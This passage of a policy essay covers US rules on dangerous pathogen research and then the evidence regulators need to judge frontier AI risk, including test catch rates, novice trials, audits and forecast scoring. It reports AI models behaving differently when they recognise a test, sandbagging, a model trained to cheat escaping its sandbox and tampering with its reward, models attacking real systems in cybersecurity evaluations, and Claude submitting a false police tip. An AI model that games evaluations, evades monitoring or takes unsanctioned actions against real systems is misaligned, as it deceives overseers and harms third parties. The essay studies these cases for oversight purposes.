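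The US Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, reviewed proposed research on enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential before NIH could fund it. Reviewers considered eight criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic. The last criterion helps screen out work on viruses that would never arise naturally. Studying such viruses offers little protection, and the laboratory becomes the main source of danger.

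Only four proposals went through this process in seven years. Reviewers approved two with changes, allowed the less dangerous parts of a third, and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of 361 biosafety professionals, 63 said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either many of them had misunderstood the definition, or the process was missing most of the research it was meant to catch. Both explanations would suggest a problem with the definition, which had become less likely to stop harmless work but perhaps also less likely to stop dangerous work.

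### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend "dangerous" gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. Staff at NIH's infectious disease institute listed projects that might qualify, then removed those they judged not dangerous. NIH's leadership called this inappropriate and told them to submit the whole list, according to OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*.

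US agencies paused 40 biological research projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some were antibody studies, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Pausing all suspicious work and reviewing it later is defensible if the review is quick. But the White House missed its 2025 deadline for the new policy (Reason, 2025) and didn't approve one until 20 July 2026.

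The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) applies to all biological agents. It prohibits federal funding for international research that involves countries or organisations of concern, and for dangerous gain-of-function research. Research falls into the second category if it seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or resistant to useful drugs, and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". If a project only "could potentially" produce one of the outcomes, an independent board must review it, within 90 days if possible.

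A standard way to learn how tuberculosis might become resistant to a new drug is to expose the bacteria to the drug and see which ones survive. The aim is to find drug resistance, one of the seven outcomes, so the decision on the project depends on whether a resistant strain "could" have serious consequences for society. Almost any resistant strain could, if "could" includes unlikely events. According to a footnote, benefits for new medicines should count against the harm, but the footnote gives no method for weighing them.

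The penalties encourage scientists to err toward reporting danger. A scientist who wrongly reports that a project is harmless may lose all federal life sciences funding for up to five years, and the board may audit up to a quarter of all reports of harmless projects each year. A scientist who wrongly reports a possible danger has to write a risk assessment and wait. Many will presumably do the paperwork or choose another project, whatever they think of the danger.

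The government's summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, calls the policy "a single, clear standard". But Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks agencies could apply it in ways that range from too permissive to too restrictive, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. ASM (2026), the US microbiologists' society, objected that the policy seems to apply the word "dangerous" to some research that followed all the earlier guidance.

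The policy can miss dangers too. It doesn't prohibit privately funded experiments, and it normally allows purely computational work, even when the aim is to design new forms of biological agents.

It is unclear when the suspended scientists will get an answer. The policy gives agencies 120 days to publish guidance in one passage and 180 days in another, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period and says the suspension will end once the guidance and the review board exist. In September the 40 projects were still on hold, more than a year after the order.

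### When someone misreads an unclear rule

A wrong answer about a project could also lead to a lawsuit. Under the new policy, grant recipients must confirm that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. The term comes from the False Claims Act, which penalises people who knowingly make false claims for public money. Whether a scientist who misread the definition is liable may therefore depend on whether the misreading counts as knowing or reckless. The Supreme Court has answered that question differently under different statutes.

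*Safeco v. Burr* (2007) concerned a law that requires insurers to notify customers when a credit report leads them to raise a price. Safeco thought this didn't apply to the first price it offered a new customer. The US Supreme Court decided that Safeco was wrong but not reckless, because its reading was "not objectively unreasonable". The text was unclear, and no appeals court or regulator had given authoritative guidance. The Court added that if a company's reading was reasonable, evidence of its bad faith would make no difference.

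*United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023) arose under the False Claims Act. Pharmacies had to tell government health programmes their "usual and customary" prices, and two chains allegedly reported their full prices while charging many customers less. The companies argued that the phrase was ambiguous and that a reasonable person could have read it their way. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the test was what the companies themselves believed when they submitted the claims. A company that knew of a substantial risk that its claims were false, and submitted them anyway, couldn't rely on a more favourable reading its lawyers thought of later.

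Suppose an AI developer's framework requires extra safeguards for "highly autonomous" models, and the developer releases a model without them because it reads the phrase narrowly. A court then decides that the narrow reading was wrong.

| What happened at the company | Under *Safeco* | Under *SuperValu* |
|---|---|---|
| The reading was reasonable and managers believed it | Not reckless | Not reckless |
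| The reading was reasonable but managers thought it was probably wrong | Not reckless | Reckless or knowing |
| The reading was unreasonable but managers sincerely believed it | Could be reckless | Undecided |

The last case is undecided because the Court declined to say whether the False Claims Act also covers people who fail to notice an obvious risk. Recklessness in tort differs from recklessness in the Model Penal Code on the same point.

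Neither decision would directly help a developer under California's SB 53, which penalises a departure from a framework regardless of what the developer was thinking. *SuperValu* would apply if the developer had falsely certified its compliance to win a government contract. A court might also find either approach useful when deciding whether to award punitive damages.

The *Safeco* standard would protect the more worrying kind of developer, one that suspected it was breaking its promise but whose lawyer could find a reasonable reading that allowed its conduct. It would also give companies more reason to keep their frameworks vague. The *SuperValu* standard would catch such a developer but give staff another reason to put less in writing. The False Claims Act limits this problem by also covering deliberate ignorance. Regulators could do more by answering developers' questions in writing before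 a release. A developer would then have little to fear if it followed the answer, and would struggle to defend its own reading as reasonable if it didn't.

### What each remedy lets through

Each of these ways of protecting safe conduct also protects some dangerous conduct.

| Remedy | Example | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | Maine's medical guidelines | Dangers that the conditions don't mention |
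| Exemption | The 10 virus projects | Dangerous work that officials consider urgent |
| Compensation fund | The 1986 vaccine Act | Avoidable dangers in a product's design |
| Good-faith defence | *Safeco*, *SuperValu* | Harm from honest mistakes, and under *Safeco* from some dishonest ones |

A remedy for wrongly penalised safe conduct can also let dangerous conduct through, and how much it lets through depends largely on how well it separates the two. Suppose a pause stops 100 projects, of which 5 are dangerous. If officials exempt half of them for reasons unrelated to risk, they free about 47 safe projects and 2 or 3 dangerous ones. If they examine the risk and judge 9 in 10 projects correctly, they free about 85 safe projects and, on average, half a dangerous one. However, the second method needs reviewers who can judge risk that accurately.

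A compensation fund doesn't try to separate safe conduct from reckless conduct. The tax that funds compensation for vaccine injuries depends on how many diseases a vaccine prevents, not on how many people it injures, so a manufacturer pays no more for a worse design. A fund for AI could charge more for riskier models if someone could measure the risk. It would suit frequent, moderate harms, such as those caused by bad medical advice. A catastrophe such as a pandemic could exhaust the fund, and preventing one would be much better than compensating its victims.

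A good-faith defence is easiest to justify as a protection from punishment, because fining someone for an honest misreading does little to prevent other misreadings. But good faith is a bad reason to let the conduct continue. If a developer sincerely misunderstands a containment rule, a regulator should be able to stop the work at once and still decide not to fine the company.

For catastrophic risks, exemptions and safe harbours are more promising, if they depend on evidence about the particular model and expire when the model or the evidence changes. NIH used a similar condition during the 2014 pause. It let a grant for coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology go ahead, but required the scientists to stop and report it if an altered virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original. A regulator could likewise let a developer continue training until the model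 reached a stated score on a test. The developer would avoid a long pause over a danger that might never appear, though this would depend on the developer running the test and reporting the result promptly.

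## What evidence would draw the line more accurately?

A regulator that lets a developer continue until a model reaches a set test score needs to know how often the test is wrong. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much can depend on the test's error rate.

Suppose that one frontier model in 20 is dangerous to release, and that a test catches 80% of the dangerous models and clears 90% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous, and the test wrongly clears 10 of them. It also clears 855 of the 950 safe models. The chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous is therefore

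10 / (10 + 855) ≈ 1.2%

If releasing a dangerous model does 50 times as much harm as restricting a safe one, restricting a model is justified when the chance that it is dangerous is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. Below that threshold, the regulator should allow the release.

If the test catches only 50% of dangerous models, it wrongly clears 25 of the 50, along with 855 safe models. The chance that a cleared model is dangerous is then 25 / (25 + 855), or about 2.8%, which is high enough that the regulator should restrict it. The test is then useless, because the regulator would restrict the model whatever the result. This is the case whenever the test catches less than about 66% of dangerous models.

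It also flips if one model in 10 is dangerous instead of one in 20, even with the better test, because the chance of danger after a clean result is then about 2.4%. For real frontier models, nobody knows the catch rate or the share that are dangerous, but several kinds of evidence would narrow the range for both.

### Trials with novices

Controlled trials would give the most direct evidence of whether a model helps novices make weapons. Researchers would randomly assign novices to use either the model or only the internet, then compare how many in each group completed a harmless stand-in for the dangerous work. Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 made a similar comparison, but only of written plans.

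A laboratory trial would have to be large. If 5% of novices could finish the work with the internet alone and 10% could finish it with the model, researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 75 in each group, they would fail to detect it about four times in five. A small trial that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

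Testing one step at a time can also be misleading. If a model raises the chance of success at each of five steps from 50% to 60%, no single result looks alarming. But the chance of completing all five rises from about 3% to about 8%.

Participants also need training in using the model and access to a version without its safeguards. Otherwise, the trial partly measures their inexperience or the company's filters.

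Good trials would probably do most to reduce false alarms, because a large one could show that any effect is small and spare a company some precautionary safeguards. A trial could also reveal a risk that the written tests missed, if novices got more practical help than those tests had suggested.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, is well placed to compare models from different companies. In two years, AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in fields including chemistry and biology.

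### Measuring how much a test misses

Evaluators can estimate a test's catch rate by trying it on models they know to be dangerous or have deliberately made dangerous. In December 2025, AISI published a comparison of ten methods for detecting "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its real ability on a test. The comparison used an auditing game, in which one team prepared models that might be sandbagging and another team tried to work out which ones were.

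Anthropic has trained a model that could serve a similar purpose for bad behaviour. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training it in 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its isolated environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's publicly available models did not behave as badly in the same cybersecurity simulations. An evaluator could check whether a proposed test distinguishes this model from ordinary ones.

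But one such model is not enough to measure a catch rate. If a test caught 16 out of 20 planted models, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, so the regulator in the example wouldn't know whether the rate was above 66%. If the test caught 80 out of 100, the range would be about 71% to 87%, and the regulator could allow the release.

Even then, planted dangers may be easier to find than accidental ones. AISI had a similar problem with a monitor it built to detect cheating. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, then used examples of cheating people had found by hand to estimate how much the monitor missed. Since the monitor might miss other cases, AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

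### Models that recognise a test

A test can also miss a danger if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the most capable models are generally becoming harder for people to oversee. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

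Other developers' models recognise tests too. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as US models within a few months.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently because of it. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or even whether it got better or worse.

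A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce how often it cheats. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). The experiment used one artificial task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

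If an evaluator ran that task five times, they would have about an 87% chance of seeing Fable 5.2 cheat without the extra line and a 30% chance with it. With the line, they would need about 29 runs to reach 87%. More runs can therefore compensate for some test recognition, but not if the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test.

In the worked example, the better test would catch fewer than 66% of dangerous models if about 18% of those it would otherwise catch recognised the test and behaved well.

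Evaluators can make their tests more realistic. AISI simulated a programming assistant working inside an AI company, which substantially reduced how often models considered that they might be in a test. Evaluators could also run each test with and without an explicit notice, as peralice did, and publish the difference.

Bad behaviour in a test is still informative when the model thinks the test is simulated. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a cybersecurity exercise, Anthropic recreated the exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, which might tempt a developer to dismiss their behaviour.

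In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often used invalid arguments to justify its belief that it was in a simulation, and often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

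### Incidents, and the runs they came from

Real incidents aren't artificial the way tests are, but somebody has to notice them. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and carry out tasks on random web pages. One page had a Philadelphia police form for tips about an unsolved murder, and the model submitted an invented account of seeing someone near the scene. Anthropic had told it not to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it not to submit forms.

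Anthropic found Claude's false homicide tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Going by the dates in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic took another nine days to tell the Philadelphia police, who had not known about it. The police website had marked the tip as spam, and nobody had investigated it. The department still called the delay "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

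Anthropic made the case public on 9 October, along with others in which Claude had run commands on outside servers or worked around restrictions to reach data. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described the real-world impact of the cases as minimal. That seems fair, but Anthropic took ten weeks to notice the false tip, and its monitoring may be just as slow to catch a dangerous mistake.

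Such delays arose partly because, before the summer's incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only after the evaluations had finished. A company that reviews one transcript in ten will miss about nine in ten one-off incidents, however good its reviewers are.

A list of incidents doesn't show how often a model misbehaves unless the developer also reports how many runs it examined. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual safeguards were off.

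Anthropic's searches of its own records produce very different rates. In July it reported three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, so the rate was 1 in 23,500. It later found a fourth incident among transcripts with internet access that the first search had overlooked. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The four incidents together involved seven runs, a rate of about 1 in 69 million.

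Most of the transcripts behind the last figure probably gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone, so the figure is less reassuring than it sounds. A regulator would learn more from knowing how many runs gave a model internet access, a hacking task and no safeguards. The rate in ordinary use matters too, but it doesn't measure how often models attack when they have the opportunity.

Near misses can be more useful than incidents because they are more common. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for cheating, broken tasks or configuration errors. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives. If developers recorded how often reviewers did this, a regulator could estimate, before anyone is hurt, how many dangers human review misses.

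### Audits and insurance

A company's first account of an incident can be wrong. In July, Anthropic wrote that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it had rerun the models from various points in the incidents, sometimes after changing the evidence they saw. It then concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way. It also concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

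An independent auditor can check such conclusions. METR agreed to investigate the incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to further transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. But the investigation, like most outside testing, depended on the developer's consent. In *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Jones (2026) reports that Anthropic released the model in September without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute.

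Evaluators can be unavailable too. AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity evaluations to improve its own security after Mythos 5 acted against real people in its tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute could resume most of its evaluation work only around the end of September.

Audits need testing as well. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in the four incidents. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. A regulator could give auditors a set of models, some with planted faults, and count both the faults they missed and the sound models they rejected. The yearly audits that Illinois will require won't produce these figures, since they mainly check whether a company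 followed its own framework.

Insurers would have a financial reason to collect this kind of evidence. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear security that found that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge operators by how well they manage risk, rather than by whether they meet minimum rules. Insurers could ask AI developers for similar evidence before pricing their coverage.

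Records of actual losses would be more objective, but none exist for catastrophes caused by frontier AI. Even if ten developers each worked for five years without a catastrophe, that record would be compatible with a yearly risk of nearly 6% per developer. Claims for smaller harms, such as deleted data or bad advice, could accumulate sooner and show which precautions are associated with fewer losses, but they would be a poor guide to catastrophes.

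### Estimates that someone can score

Developers already make judgements about risk before they release models, but they often word them too vaguely for anyone to check later. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic called it "unlikely" that its models had strong covert capabilities and "very unlikely" that they had severe, pervasive misalignment the company didn't know about. One reader could take "very unlikely" to mean 10% and another 0.1%. An earlier report's claim that Anthropic's models from summer 2025 did not pose a "significant risk" of sabotage is no easier to check.

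To be scorable, an estimate needs a number, a date, a description of what would count as correct, and wording that stays fixed. Three days after publishing *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, rather than the whole system. Corrections like this are welcome, but a forecaster should record them as new estimates and leave the original unchanged.

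A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Imagine that a company gives a 5% chance that outside testers will break its filter within 90 days of a release. It makes the same forecast for ten releases, and testers succeed in four of them. The company's average score is

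(6 × 0.05² + 4 × 0.95²) / 10 ≈ 0.36

An outsider who forecast 40% each time would score 0.24. A regulator would have good reason to trust the outsider more and to distrust the company's next low estimate. Over time, such scores could reduce misses by overconfident developers and false alarms by overcautious ones.

Scoring forecasts against outcomes doesn't work directly for rare catastrophes. If one developer puts the chance of catastrophe from a release at 1 in 100, another puts it at 1 in 10,000, and nothing happens, both get a score of almost zero. Even if the first estimate were right, there would be a 5% chance of 300 releases in a row without a catastrophe, so it would take about 300 comparable releases to give strong evidence against that estimate. Developers change their models and safeguards long before then. If a catastrophe did happen, the evidence would come too late to prevent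 it.

Forecasters can instead predict individual steps that might lead to a catastrophe, such as how often testers get past a filter, how long staff take to respond to an alert, or how much a model helps novices in a trial. Someone who predicts these well deserves more trust when forecasting the whole chain, though they could still be badly wrong about the steps nobody has observed. Organisations other than AI developers can also make forecasts. For example, Bengio and colleagues drew on research by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Forecasting Research Institute for their scenarios of future AI.

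### What could be available by the end of 2028

Some of this evidence already exists in companies' records, while some would take a year or more to produce.

| Evidence | When it could be ready | Who holds it or could produce it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers of runs behind incidents, and detection times | Within months | Developers, AISI | Embarrassment and fear of lawsuits |
| Dated forecasts | First scores within a year | Developers, outside forecasters | Developers prefer vague wording |
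| Catch rates on planted models | About a year | Developers, AISI, METR | Training enough models, and access to them |
| Large laboratory trials with novices | One to two years | Developers, governments | Cost, and results that could help attackers |
| Insurance losses from smaller harms | Two years or more | Insurers, developers | Few claims, and confidential settlements |

A trial's results would be useful even if the developer replaced the model before the trial ended, as long as researchers had also run the quick tests on that model. They could then see how well the quick tests predict practical help and interpret the next model's quick-test results accordingly.

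Some reasons for secrecy are good. Anthropic did not name the organisations affected by the incidents it disclosed in October, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. An attacker could learn from the detailed results of a biological trial which steps are hardest and where a model helps most. Competition is a weaker reason, but it led Anthropic to redact much of the evidence METR used to assess how fast the company's research was accelerating.

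A regulator could avoid many of these objections by collecting the details in confidence and publishing only totals. None of the objections justifies withholding the number of runs behind an incident or the number of days it took to discover, since neither figure would help an attacker. California, New York and Illinois could start by adding both figures to the incident reports their laws require, and by asking for them even when nobody was hurt.
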